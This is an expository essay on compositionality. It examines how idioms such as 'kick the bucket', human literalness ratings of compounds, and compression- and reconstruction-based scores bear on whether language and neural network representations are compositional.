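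For logic, Zadrozny proposes Boolean polynomials, formulas built from operations such as "and" and "or". His example is a perverse semantics on which "a or (b and c)" means "(a or b) and c". The sentence is then true when a and c are true and b is false, but false when a and b are true and c is false. In both cases a is true and "b and c" is false, so the composing function would have to give different outputs for the same inputs.

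This argument rules out every function of the truth values, whether or not it is a Boolean polynomial. The perverse semantics fails because its meanings must remain truth values, whereas Zadrozny's tables can accommodate it by replacing the truth values with other meanings. Once "not" is available, requiring Boolean polynomials excludes no further functions, because formulas with "and", "or" and "not" can express every function from truth values to truth values, including all 16 two-place connectives.

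Zadrozny acknowledges that polynomials cannot be the right class of functions in general. Semanticists often treat the meanings of verbs as predicates that apply to the meanings of nouns, and for more complicated sentences they also need functions that take other functions as inputs. Allowing such functions without restriction would also allow his tables again.

### Addition and other linear maps

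Activation vectors are lists of numbers, so restrictions of this kind do make sense for them. The simplest would require the vector of a phrase to be the sum of a contribution from each part. Writing m for the vector of a phrase, this implies

m(kick the bucket) = m(kick the stone) + m(lift the bucket) − m(lift the stone).

The vectors of three literal phrases thus determine the vector of the fourth, so the fourth cannot be an idiom unless the idiom's vector happens to match. Uselis and colleagues used this property to prove that a few training combinations are enough for all the rest.

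But requiring addition also excludes regular patterns. Suppose a single number measures approval, with "good" at 2 and "bad" at −2. Let "very" double the number and "slightly" halve it, so that "very good" is 4, "slightly good" is 1 and "slightly bad" is −1. By the additive formula, "very bad" would be 4 + (−1) − 1 = 2, the same as "good", instead of −4. The rule for "very" is simple and works for any new adjective on the scale, but it uses multiplication. A test that accepted only addition would also reject the models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, which combined color and shape by multiplication.

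Allowing multiplication can make the class too large again. Suppose the composing function first binds the verb to the noun with Smolensky's tensor product, which multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other, and then applies a linear map. If the vectors of 10 verbs are linearly independent, and so are those of 100 nouns, as is easily possible when vectors have thousands of entries, then the 1,000 tensor products are linearly independent too. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any targets, so it can give all 1,000 phrases, including "kick the bucket", arbitrary meanings.

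### Limiting the cost of interpretation

Pagin and Westerståhl point out that compositionality does not guarantee that a hearer can interpret a sentence quickly, or even that the meanings are computable. Pagin (2011), in *Compositionality, Complexity, and Evolution*, argues in the other direction, from a limit on the cost of interpretation to compositionality. He measures cost by counting how often a hearer applies a rewrite rule, which replaces one expression with another. An example that he takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson needs two rules:

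- µ(Annette) → the person Annette
- µ(the father of x) → the father of µ(x)

"The father of the father of the father of Annette" contains four symbols if "the father of" counts as one, and interpreting it takes four steps. A third rule that handled two occurrences of "the father of" at once would reduce this to three steps but make the system larger. Pagin therefore considers systems with no more rules than they need. He calls such a system maximally efficient if the number of steps never exceeds the number of symbols.

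Pagin reports a proof that for languages without variables, maximal efficiency implies compositionality. He contrasts compositional semantics with a semantics whose rules may use the parts themselves as well as their meanings. Such a semantics can be computable without being compositional, but he argues that the number of steps then grows exponentially with the length of the expression. For example, if interpreting each level of a phrase required interpreting the level below it twice, a phrase 30 levels deep would take more than a billion steps.

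Pagin concludes that even requiring tractable computation forces compositionality. This must be a claim about what non-compositional rules allow in general, because some of them need little computation. For example, a rule that takes a word in quotation marks to stand for the word itself needs only one step, and Pagin notes that a simple semantics for quotation can violate the substitution test.

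The limit does not exclude idioms. A rule that rewrites "kick the bucket" as "die" takes one step, which is fewer than the literal interpretation needs. A language of 1,000 sentences with arbitrary meanings could have a separate rule for each sentence, and a hearer would then interpret each one in a single step. Requiring as few rules as possible does not help, since a system for an arbitrary list may need a rule for every item. This does not undermine Pagin's argument, which was meant to explain why a computable language should also be compositional. But a test meant to reject arbitrary lists has to count the rules as well as the steps.

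### Counting symbols instead

In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny puts the limit on the size of the whole description. Under Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, the best theory is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded with its help. Here the theory is a grammar, including its word list, and the data are sentences paired with their meanings. For simplicity, Zadrozny measures length in symbols instead of bits.

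He begins with strings that have no meanings. In the list Xa0, Yc1, Xb0, Xc0, Ya0, Yb0, the letter before the digit can be a, b or c, and the digit is always 0 except in Yc1. Writing out the list takes 25 symbols, including braces and separators, while a grammar that groups the letters into classes takes 31. Adding six more regular strings, which begin with Z and W, lengthens the list to 49 symbols, but a grammar with classes, which still has a separate rule for Yc1, needs only 39. Regularity therefore shortens a description only when a rule covers enough cases to save more symbols than it takes to write.

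His main example has 10 verbs, including "kick", and 100 nouns, including "bucket". Pairing each verb with each noun gives 1,000 two-word sentences. In a regular sentence's meaning, the verb is the action and the noun is the object. "Kick bucket" is the only idiom, with die as its action and no object.

An analyst can make this language compositional with lookup tables alone. The verb meanings take 90 symbols and the noun meanings 900. The composing function has 1,000 rows of 29 symbols each, and the idiom's row has the same form as the others. Together, the tables take 29,990 symbols.

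A shorter starting description has one rule for each sentence, containing its two words and its meaning. Each rule takes 18 symbols, for a total of 18,000. An algorithm then looks for words it can merge into a class and chooses the merger that shortens the description most. Merging two ordinary verbs replaces 200 rules with 100, whereas merging two ordinary nouns replaces only 20 with 10, so the algorithm merges verbs first. Merging "kick" with another verb would save one rule fewer than merging two ordinary verbs, because the two verbs' rules for "bucket" would have to stay separate.

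Grouping the nine ordinary verbs into one class leaves 200 rules and a description of 3,621 symbols. Grouping the 99 ordinary nouns into another then reduces the description to four rules and 294 symbols.

| Verb | Noun | Meaning | Sentences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary verb | Any ordinary noun | Regular | 891 |
| Any ordinary verb | bucket | Regular | 9 |
| kick | Any ordinary noun | Regular | 99 |
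| kick | bucket | Die | 1 |

The rule for the idiom is as long as the rule for 891 regular sentences. It cannot be merged with other rules, because any class that grouped "kick" with the other verbs and "bucket" with the other nouns would predict the literal meaning. The description thus contains the distinction that the lookup tables lacked, without anyone having to mark the idiom in advance.

### Zadrozny's definition and the verdict on "kick"

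Zadrozny turns this into a definition with three conditions. Given a set S of sentences and their parts, a meaning function µ defined on some or all of S is a compositional semantics for S if:

- **a.** there is an operation ⊕ such that µ(s.t) = µ(s) ⊕ µ(t) for all s and t on which µ is defined, where s.t is s followed by t;
- **b.** µ is the shortest such encoding by the minimum description length principle;
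- **c.** no meaning function defined on a larger part of S satisfies a and b.

Condition a is the standard definition for a language with one operation. It is still needed, because a short description need not be compositional. For example, the rule D × 10^length(N) + N for numerals is very short, but grammar DN fails the substitution test. In 2005, Henry Brighton simulated learners that each adopted the shortest description of a sample of the previous learner's language. After several generations, arbitrary languages became approximately compositional. Pagin objects that Brighton compared compositional languages only with random ones and left out languages that have a short description but aren't compositional, the kind that Zadrozny's condition a excludes.

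Zadrozny applies the definition to his example by first leaving both "kick" and "bucket" out of the regular part. He then extends that part to all 100 nouns and declares the result the largest compositional semantics for the language. Since only "kick" is still missing, he says there is now a formal basis for calling the verb rather than the noun idiomatic.

Zadrozny's conditions do not support this choice. Leaving out "kick" keeps 9 × 100 = 900 sentences, while leaving out "bucket" keeps 10 × 99 = 990, so "bucket" would be the better word to leave out by number of sentences covered. If "larger" means that one set contains the other, neither choice is better. In his notation, the classes and the single rule take 242 symbols either way. The full grammars also tie at 283 symbols, whether "bucket" joins the other nouns wherever the verb is not "kick" or "kick" joins the other verbs wherever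 the noun is not "bucket".

There is also a tension between conditions b and c. If b compares functions with different coverage, it favors covering as little as possible, since leaving out both words takes only 240 symbols and covering a single sentence would take far fewer. If b compares only functions with the same coverage, c can extend the semantics to all 1,000 sentences. Zadrozny says that ⊕ cannot cover the idiom, but condition a allows ⊕ a special case, as in his own lookup tables, and the extra rule adds only 18 symbols. On this reading, the idiom belongs to the compositional semantics, and neither word is responsible for it.

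Elsewhere Zadrozny suggests a criterion that avoids choosing between the words. A still shorter grammar, with 262 symbols, puts all the verbs in one class and all the nouns in another, and adds a rule for the idiom. "Kick bucket" then has both a literal and an idiomatic meaning, as in English. He proposes that in grammars like this one, an expression is idiomatic if its meaning has a more specific definition. This criterion makes the whole phrase idiomatic, which fits what Nunberg and colleagues say about "kick the bucket".

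### What the analyst still has to choose

The symbol counts depend on the notation. An ordinary finite-state grammar cannot encode the example briefly, because it cannot ensure that the verb in the meaning matches the verb in the sentence. Zadrozny therefore adds variables that take the same value wherever they occur in a rule. This makes the grammar's interpreter slightly larger, but he leaves the interpreter out of the count because its size is the same for all the grammars he compares. In a notation based on lambda expressions (a standard way of writing functions), he estimates about 176 symbols plus the length of the interpreter.

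He defends his method by appealing to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the same in every programming language up to a constant. But some of the grammars in his example differ by only 11 symbols, so a notation with a built-in symbol for "every verb except this one" could easily change which is shorter. A change of notation is much less likely to reverse a difference between 294 symbols and 18,000.

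The analyst also chooses the operations. Zadrozny assumes that each word carries the category of noun or verb, joins words in sequence, and lets ⊕ build a list of attributes. He considers it an advantage that his definition does not require the meaning functions to have some outside property, such as being polynomials. But any notation makes some functions shorter to write than others, so choosing a notation still favors certain functions. His algorithm may also miss the shortest grammar because it takes the best merger available at each step, and for a sufficiently rich notation no algorithm can find the shortest grammar in every case.

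Even with all these choices settled, the three conditions do not rule out an arbitrary language. Suppose each of the 1,000 sentences had a meaning drawn at random from those in the example. Few or no mergers would then shorten the description, so the shortest encoding would be close to the original list. That list would satisfy condition a, because the words still differ in meaning, and it could satisfy b and c as well. Both languages would then be compositional under Zadrozny's definition, although the description has fewer than 300 symbols for the example language and about 18,000 for the random one.

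## Replacing yes or no with a degree

The standard definition applies to every complex expression in a language, so a single failure makes the whole language non-compositional. In the toy language, the second meaning function failed only because "hounds bark" meant r instead of p. It would still fail if the language had a million other sentences that caused no trouble, and the definition would not distinguish that case from one in which almost every sentence caused trouble.

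An analyst can avoid such failures with idioms by listing them as separate units, but context-sensitive words are harder to isolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, in which someone has painted a brown maple leaf green and a speaker points at it and says "This leaf is green". That seems true if the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration, but false if the speaker is trying to identify the tree. The words and their arrangement are the same both times. If the words also have the same meanings, something else affects what the speaker says. Many adjectives behave like this, so Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that human language fails the definition even though people consider it largely compositional.

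### Petersen's case for degrees

*Degrees of Compositionality (In the Realm of Idioms)* (Petersen, 2025) argues that the parts of an expression and their structure help determine its meaning but often do not determine it fully. Conventions, speakers' intentions and figures of speech contribute the rest. "Dogs bark and snow is white" gets its meaning almost entirely from its parts, while "swallow your pride" gets only some of its meaning from them. The minimum requirement for compositionality is that the meaning of the whole depends at least partly on the parts.

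Petersen argues partly by ruling out alternatives. Abandoning compositionality would mean losing a good explanation of many phrases, such as "music festival" and "in 1967". Ignoring the exceptions would leave out idioms, irregular verbs, metaphors, quotations and much else. The linguist Ray Jackendoff accounts for both the regular phrases and the exceptions by distinguishing meanings that speakers compute from meanings they store whole, but Petersen objects that this still restricts where compositionality applies.

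The direct evidence that compositionality comes in degrees is from idioms. Petersen ranks four types of idiom from most to least compositional. Many linguists treat idioms as entirely non-compositional, so if even idioms vary in degree, the rest of language probably does too.

| Example | Parts of the phrase match parts of its meaning | Figurative |
|---|---|---|
| pop the question | Yes | No |
| time and again | No | No |
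| pull strings | Yes | Yes |
| kick the bucket | No | Yes |

Even "kick the bucket" keeps something of its literal meaning. Kicks are sudden, and the idiom suits a sudden death better than a slow one. Speakers can also play on the literal words. Asked whether an old lady has finally kicked the bucket, someone can answer that she "barely nudged it".

These observations are good evidence that the literal words have some influence. The ranking is less secure, because it depends on counting figurative meaning as a bigger departure from compositionality than a mismatch of parts. If the mismatch counted as the bigger departure, "pull strings" would rank above "time and again". Petersen admits that ranking "time and again" so high is controversial, and doubts that there is a single best ranking. The ranking also has no units, so we cannot use it to measure how compositional a whole language is.

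Petersen's view also concerns the somewhat different question of why expressions have the meanings they do, so Petersen can count the possible origin of "kick the bucket" in hanging as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers do not usually read the standard definition as a claim about explanation. Even if the phrase did originate in hanging, learners still have to memorize its meaning.

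### The case for keeping yes or no

On the opposing view, compositionality is a property of a particular semantics and has no degrees. A composing function either exists or does not, regardless of how many expressions are unproblematic.

Someone who holds this view can attribute apparent degrees of compositionality to the analyst's earlier choices, such as how many exceptions to list. Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms. If an analyst lists each of them as a unit, the dictionary will be long, but the semantics can still be fully compositional.

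Another choice is how much context to admit. The encyclopedia distinguishes an expression's standing meaning, which convention fixes, from its occasion meaning, which also depends on the situation. If "green" has a different occasion meaning when the speaker is sorting leaves than when identifying trees, then the two uses of "This leaf is green" combine different meanings and are not a counterexample to compositionality. Other philosophers reply that the sentence is true both times but sometimes misleading, or that the words determine only part of what the speaker says. Under each proposal, the language simply counts as compositional, but the proposals differ in how much they leave to context. Semantic minimalists think that only a few words, such as "here" and "now", depend on context, while radical contextualists think that nearly all words do.

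A language can also pass the substitution test for one kind of meaning and fail it for the other. Suppose that on 4 January 2000 someone says of John, "He left two days ago." This has the same occasion meaning as "He left on 2 January 2000." But the two sentences differ in meaning after the words "Over the years, John told me that", because "two days ago" then counts back from each time John spoke. Occasion meanings therefore seem to fail the test here, while standing meanings can still pass, since the standing meaning of "two days ago" differs from that of a date. Averaging the two results and calling English half compositional would be misleading.

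The binary view is right about the standard definition, but languages that meet it still differ in degree, by how many exceptions or how much context they need. One language may need three exceptions and another 25,000, and anyone who wants to predict how a network will handle new combinations needs to know which is which.

### What can vary

"More compositional" can mean that more expressions follow a rule, that the rule predicts each meaning more closely, or that the rule is simpler. A language can be more compositional in one of these senses without being more compositional in the others, as three imaginary languages of 1,000 two-word sentences show.

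| Language | Sentences that follow the rule exactly | How well the rule predicts meanings | Length of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular except for one idiom | 999 | Perfectly, except for the idiom | Short |
| Regular, but context shifts every meaning slightly | 0 | Closely | Short |
| Arbitrary, without synonyms | 1,000 | Perfectly | As long as the list of sentences |

The arbitrary language scores best on everything except the length of its rule, because that rule is just a lookup table. The language with slight shifts scores very badly if we count only the sentences that follow its rule exactly, although the rule would be very useful to a learner. A single score has to combine these properties or leave some of them out.

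Petersen ranks idioms mostly by how well the parts predict the whole. Zadrozny's symbol counts measured the length of the rules. Most numerical scores for neural networks measure how close the prediction is, and any limit they place on the rule comes from choosing in advance which composing functions to allow.

### Ratings of noun compounds

People can judge how compositional a phrase is by degree. In *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns*, Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar (2011) collected ratings for 90 English compounds through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw five examples of a compound in use, chose the definition that fitted most often, and rated how literal the phrase was from 0 to 5. In two other tasks, they rated how literally the phrase used its first word and its second word. Thirty people did each task, which gave 8,100 ratings before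 the researchers removed unreliable ones.

| Compound | First word | Second word | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| climate change | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.97 |
| polo shirt | 1.73 | 5.00 | 3.37 |
| grandfather clock | 0.43 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| night owl | 4.47 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| gravy train | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The averages for whole phrases cover the scale fairly evenly, with no clear division into two groups. But Reddy and colleagues deliberately chose compounds of different kinds, so the spread doesn't show how common intermediate cases are in English. A middling average can also hide disagreement. "Brass ring" averaged 3.72 with a standard deviation of 1.84, which is large on a six-point scale. The correlation between two participants' ratings averaged 0.52 for whole phrases and was somewhat higher for single words.

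A weighted sum of the two word ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in the phrase ratings. The first word's rating alone accounted for 61%, and the second word's for 51%. This simple rule combines ratings, not meanings. Someone who learns that "polo" scores 1.73 and "shirt" 5.00 can estimate the score of "polo shirt" but still doesn't know what a polo shirt looks like. Literalness also leaves out the relation between the words. "Swimming pool" scored 4.87, although neither word's meaning includes the fact that the pool is for swimming in.

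Later datasets are larger or cover other languages. LADEC, published in 2019, has 8,956 English compounds, with ratings of how well the parts predict the compound's meaning and how much of its own meaning each part keeps. Researchers have also collected ratings for German, French and Portuguese, and *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (2025) adds a dataset for Irish.

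### Comparing language models with the ratings

*The aftermath of compounds* (2025) compared human ratings with scores from BERT, an early language model whose vectors depend on context, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. BERT did better than GloVe at matching the ratings of how transparent a compound's meaning is, but its correlations were only 0.23 in an analysis based on word frequency and 0.10 in one based on predictability.

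More recent models are harder to assess. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied BERT and three newer models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, that turn text into vectors. They tried to predict each LADEC compound's vector from the vectors of its two words, using six kinds of composing function. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also measured how far these similarities differed from those between random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

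| Model | Similarity, adding the two vectors | Similarity, fitted linear function | Difference from random pairs, fitted linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest similarities of the four models, but it ranks as the least compositional because its similarities differ least from those of random pairs (last column). Its vectors for unrelated compounds are already similar to each other, so a close prediction is weaker evidence of compositionality.

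These figures measure how predictable the vectors are, not whether they match people's judgments of which compounds are transparent. Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and predicted their vectors about as well as those of real compounds (0.925 against 0.914 for Mistral's model with the fitted linear function). They take this to suggest that compositionality comes from a model's architecture rather than its training data. But all the models had been trained, so separating the two causes would require a comparison with untrained ones. The result could also partly reflect spelling, because "zoodough" contains both "zoo" and "dough".

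### Topological similarity

When a whole set of representations needs one score, researchers often use topological similarity, which some papers call topographic similarity. It asks whether things with similar descriptions have similar representations. Let wᵢ be the symbolic description of object i and zᵢ its representation. The score is a correlation over all pairs of objects:

ρ = corr(d_W(wᵢ, wⱼ), d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

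The analyst has to supply the descriptions, a distance d_W between descriptions, a distance d_Z between representations, and a type of correlation. Elmoznino and colleagues use the Pearson correlation. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) uses a rank correlation. A different choice can change the score even if the representations stay the same.

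Suppose four objects each have two attributes that can be 0 or 1, and each object gets a code of two symbols. One coding scheme copies both attributes. Another copies the first but replaces the second with the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the attributes differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Object | Copying code | Exclusive-or code |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
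| 11 | 11 | 10 |

Let the distance between two objects, or between two codes, be the number of positions at which they differ.

| Pair of objects | Distance between objects | Distance in copying code | Distance in exclusive-or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

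The copying code preserves every distance, so its score is 1. For the exclusive-or code, each column averages 4/3. The products of each pair's two deviations from that average add up to −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5. A rank correlation gives the same result.

Both codes give each object its own pair of symbols, and both follow a rule that fits in a few words. The second rule is also easy to reverse, since the exclusive-or of the two symbols gives the second attribute. Yet the second code scores −0.5, below the average of 0 for a random assignment of the four symbol pairs. Of the 24 possible assignments, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5. All 24 follow rules of this kind, in which each symbol is one of the attributes or their exclusive-or, sometimes with 0 and 1 swapped. So two thirds of the codes in this small world score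 badly, although none of them is truly arbitrary.

Larger examples do include arbitrary codes, but the score still doesn't track how simple the rule is. Exclusive-or is addition that wraps around at 2. If each attribute has 25 values, numbered from 0 to 24, the corresponding code keeps the first attribute and replaces the second with the sum of the two, wrapping around at 25. This code scores 0.46. A code made up of the sum and the difference of the attributes scores −0.08, almost the same as the average for random codes.

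Topological similarity measures whether nearby inputs have nearby outputs. Elmoznino and colleagues consider it a reasonable heuristic because simple functions often preserve distances. In their experiments, however, it sometimes moved in the opposite direction from their own measure. A high score is some evidence of a simple rule, but a low score is weak evidence against one.

### Tree reconstruction error

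Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how closely an explicitly compositional model can imitate the real one. Each input x needs a derivation D(x), a tree built from primitives such as "blue" and "triangle". The imitation f̂ gives each primitive p a vector ηₚ and combines vectors with a composing function, written ∗:

f̂(p) = ηₚ for a primitive p,

f̂(⟨a, b⟩) = f̂(a) ∗ f̂(b) for a tree that joins a and b.

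A search finds the primitive vectors that make the total distance between the imitation and the real representations f(x) as small as possible. The remaining distance for an input is its tree reconstruction error:

TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))).

The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs, and a lower score means a more compositional representation. The analyst must choose the derivations, the distance δ and the composing function ∗. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses a variant that takes the vectors of the parts from the language model and searches only for the composing function. It gets its derivations from annotated syntax trees and uses cosine distance for δ.

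Andreas proves that the error is zero for every input exactly when the representations satisfy the standard equation with the chosen ∗. The standard definition is therefore the zero-error case of the measure, and the measure has the same problem. If every input has its own derivation, an unrestricted composing function can always bring the error to zero. Andreas concludes that "some pre-commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable".

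The exclusive-or code shows how much the error depends on the choice of ∗. Suppose ∗ is addition and δ adds up the absolute differences between symbols. Any sum of attribute vectors gives objects 00 and 11 the same total as 01 and 10 in each position. In the second position, the code's totals are 0 and 2, so the four errors add up to at least 2. That is an average of ½ per object, no better than guessing ½ every time. But if ∗ may also multiply, it can combine the second-position values u and v as u + v − 2uv, which equals the exclusive-or, and the error is zero. The copying code has zero error under both choices.

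Korbak and colleagues tested seven measures on nine artificial codes for objects with 25 colors and 25 shapes. Six of the codes followed more complicated rules than copying, such as mixing color and shape in both symbols, and two were arbitrary. Topological similarity and most of the other measures gave low scores to several of the rule-based codes. Only tree reconstruction error with a linear composing function rated all six as highly compositional. But when they replaced the linear function with a small neural network, even the arbitrary codes had low error, because the network was flexible enough to memorize them.

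Andreas also compared the measure with the ratings by Reddy and colleagues, using vectors for words and two-word phrases trained on 250 million words of news. With word vectors combined by addition and error measured by cosine distance, the correlation between error and human rating was −0.34. As expected, phrases that people rated as less literal tended to have larger errors, but the relationship is fairly weak. "Application form" and "research project" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest. "Polo shirt" was also among the phrases with the smallest errors, although people rated it only 3.37.

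### Scores and generalization

A degree of compositionality would be most useful if it predicted how well a system handles new combinations. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described two objects to a listener in an invented code. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Codes with lower tree reconstruction error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new pairs (r = 0.50), but they tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many were trivial codes in which the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw, which made the message perfectly predictable from the parts but uninformative.

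*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports no correlation between how compositional an invented code was and how well it generalized, although new networks learned the more compositional codes more easily. Kharitonov found in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) that non-compositional codes could generalize as well or better, depending on the task.

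The scores may partly explain this. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* used measures based on whether each symbol carries information about a single attribute, and Korbak and colleagues found that such measures miss many rule-based codes. But when they trained a network to interpret their nine codes, it also generalized poorly on several of the rule-based ones. They suggest that the network lacked the capacity to learn those rules, or a bias toward them, in which case a short rule helps with new combinations only if the learner can find it.

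## Measuring compositionality by compression

To combine a rule's coverage, accuracy and length into one score, an analyst has to measure all three in the same unit. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025) use bits in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*. They consider the shortest program that prints a table Z of activation vectors, with one row for each input. Z has what they call representational compositionality to the extent that this program can describe the rows with short sequences of symbols and turn the sequences into vectors with a simple function.

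### The four parts of the program

Suppose Z has 10,000 rows of 240 bits each. A program that just stores the table takes 2.4 million bits. If the rows share structure, a shorter program can print them from four parts.

One part is W, a list of symbol sequences, one for each row. Elmoznino and colleagues call each sequence a sentence, but it need not belong to any human language. The symbols are whichever ones make the whole program shortest. For a vision model, a sentence might list the objects in a scene and the relations between them.

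The program also contains a language, p_w, which gives the probability of each possible sentence. Knowing the probabilities saves space because common sentences can have short codes. With standard coding methods, a sentence of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a sentence with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. In one of the artificial languages that Elmoznino and colleagues built, sentences have 16 words from a vocabulary of 100, but only 40 words can follow any given word. If the code ignores this limit, 1,000 sentences take about 106,300 bits. By their formulas, describing the language takes about 260 bits, and the sentences then take about 85,200.

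The third part is the meaning function, f, which turns each sentence into a vector. f will rarely reproduce the right vector exactly, so the fourth part corrects its errors. For each number in the vector, f returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the program encodes the true number using its probability under that distribution. Suppose the table records numbers in steps of 0.01, and f predicts 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correction takes about 4 bits if the true number is 2.03 and about 15 bits if it is 2.20.

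The length of the program is the sum of the four parts:

K(Z) = min [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)].

The minimum is over all choices of p_w, W and f together, because using fewer bits for one part can add more bits to another. For example, a more detailed f reduces the corrections but takes more bits to write down.

### The ratio

The score divides the length of the whole program by the length of the two parts that turn sentences into vectors:

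C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

The numerator contains everything in the denominator, so the score is never below 1. The score is high when the table holds a lot of information but a simple function can produce the table from the sentences. A network that gave every input the same vector would score 1, since the program would need no sentences. In this respect the measure improves on tree reconstruction error, which rated such trivial codes as highly compositional in Andreas's experiments.

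If the sentences are already known, as when people read English captions, there is no need to search for W. For given sentences W^L, Elmoznino and colleagues define the compositionality of the language system as

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L) = K(Z) / [K(f^L) + K(Z|W^L, f^L)],

where f^L comes from the shortest program that prints Z with those sentences as input. This version can measure a human language, a code that two networks have invented, or a way of cutting text into tokens. It can also compare a network's states with the settings of the program that generated its images.

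### A count in bits

To see how much the meaning function matters, take the table of 10,000 rows and suppose that each row goes with a sentence of three words. The vocabulary has 10 words, and all 1,000 possible sentences are equally likely. Each word takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the sentences take

10,000 × 3 × log₂ 10 ≈ 99,658 bits.

Suppose also that there is no noise, so f needs no corrections, and ignore the small fixed amount of code that every such program needs.

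If the 1,000 vectors have nothing in common, f has to be a lookup table with one 240-bit vector for each sentence. It takes 240,000 bits, and the score is

(99,658 + 240,000) / 240,000 ≈ 1.4.

Now suppose that each word has its own vector of 80 bits, and that the vector for a sentence is the vectors of its three words placed end to end. Then f needs only ten word vectors, or 800 bits, and the score is

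(99,658 + 800) / 800 ≈ 126.

The sentences take the same number of bits in both cases. They would also take that many if each were a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,000, because log₂ 1,000 is three times log₂ 10. Dividing the sentences into words therefore doesn't shorten the description of W. It shortens only the description of f, and only if the vectors are built from reusable parts. In that case, three-word sentences allow a shorter program than single symbols do. If the vectors are arbitrary, single symbols work just as well.

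Intermediate cases get intermediate scores. An idiom is a sentence whose vector does not come from its words, so f has to list it separately. Listing it takes about 10 bits to identify the sentence and 240 for its vector. The program could instead treat the idiom as an error and correct it each time it occurs, but since each sentence occurs about ten times, that could take up to 2,400 bits. The program can also use corrections when context shifts each vector slightly. The table assumes that these shifts take one bit per vector and that the sentences stay the same throughout.

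| How sentences get their vectors | Bits for f | Bits for corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors placed end to end | 800 | 0 | 126 |
| The same, with one idiom | 1,050 | 0 | 96 |
| The same, with ten idioms | 3,300 | 0 | 31 |
| The same, with small shifts from context | 800 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Arbitrarily | 240,000 | 0 | 1.4 |

The shifts lower the score more than ten idioms do because the program has to encode them in every row. This order might surprise someone who thinks of human language as mostly regular with a little context sensitivity. But the arbitrary language now comes last, even though it has no synonyms and would pass the substitution test.

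### How the measure fills the four gaps

The standard definition needs an expression for every meaning, but a neural state doesn't come with one. Compression supplies the expression, which is the sequence in W that corresponds to the state. The symbols in that sequence are the expression's constituents. Elmoznino and colleagues regard W as intrinsic to Z, even if nobody knows the best W.

The analyst doesn't have to supply a parse tree either, because any parsing rules belong to f and add to its length. A grammar with a few reusable rules adds little length, just as a program gets shorter when its author writes a function once and calls it many times.

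Any function may serve as f, including a lookup table, so there is no need to choose a class such as polynomials or linear maps in advance. But the measure counts the length of f. With 10 words and sentences of length M, a lookup table needs 10^M vectors, while a function that joins word vectors needs only 10. Other regularities also save bits. If changing "cube" to "sphere" in a description always moves the vector by the same amount, f can store that movement once and use it for every scene.

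Finally, the score is a ratio, so it can vary by degree. An exception makes f longer and an imprecise rule makes the corrections longer, but neither disqualifies the representation. However, the measure assumes that the parts are discrete. If a network's states vary smoothly, say with the angle of a light, a sequence of symbols can only approximate them. The corrections will be long and the score low, even if a simple formula links the angle to the state.

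Finding the best W is the hard part. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a method for this but did not try it. One network would rewrite each vector as a sequence of discrete tokens, a second would learn the probabilities of the sequences, and a third would reconstruct the vectors. In their experiments, they either built the vectors themselves, and so already knew a program for them, or used given sentences and measured C^L(Z).

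### Vectors built from known rules

In their first experiments, Elmoznino and colleagues generated random sentences and assigned each word in the vocabulary a random vector. They formed each sentence's vector by joining its word vectors end to end and adding a little noise. The standard setup had 1,000 sentences of 16 words, a vocabulary of 10 words, and 64 numbers in each sentence vector. They varied one setting at a time, repeated each condition with ten random seeds, and compared C(Z) with topological similarity, the correlation between distances among sentences and distances among their vectors.

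In some runs, the table had an entry for each chunk of several words instead of one for each word, so a word's contribution depended on its neighbors. In others, a grammar combined the word vectors, using a separate linear map for each rule. These runs varied in the grammar's width (the number of categories at each level of the tree) and depth (the number of levels with their own categories).

| What they increased | C(Z) | Topological similarity |
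|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | Rose | Fell |
| Size of vocabulary | Rose sharply, then fell | Fell |
| Numbers per vector | Fell | Rose |
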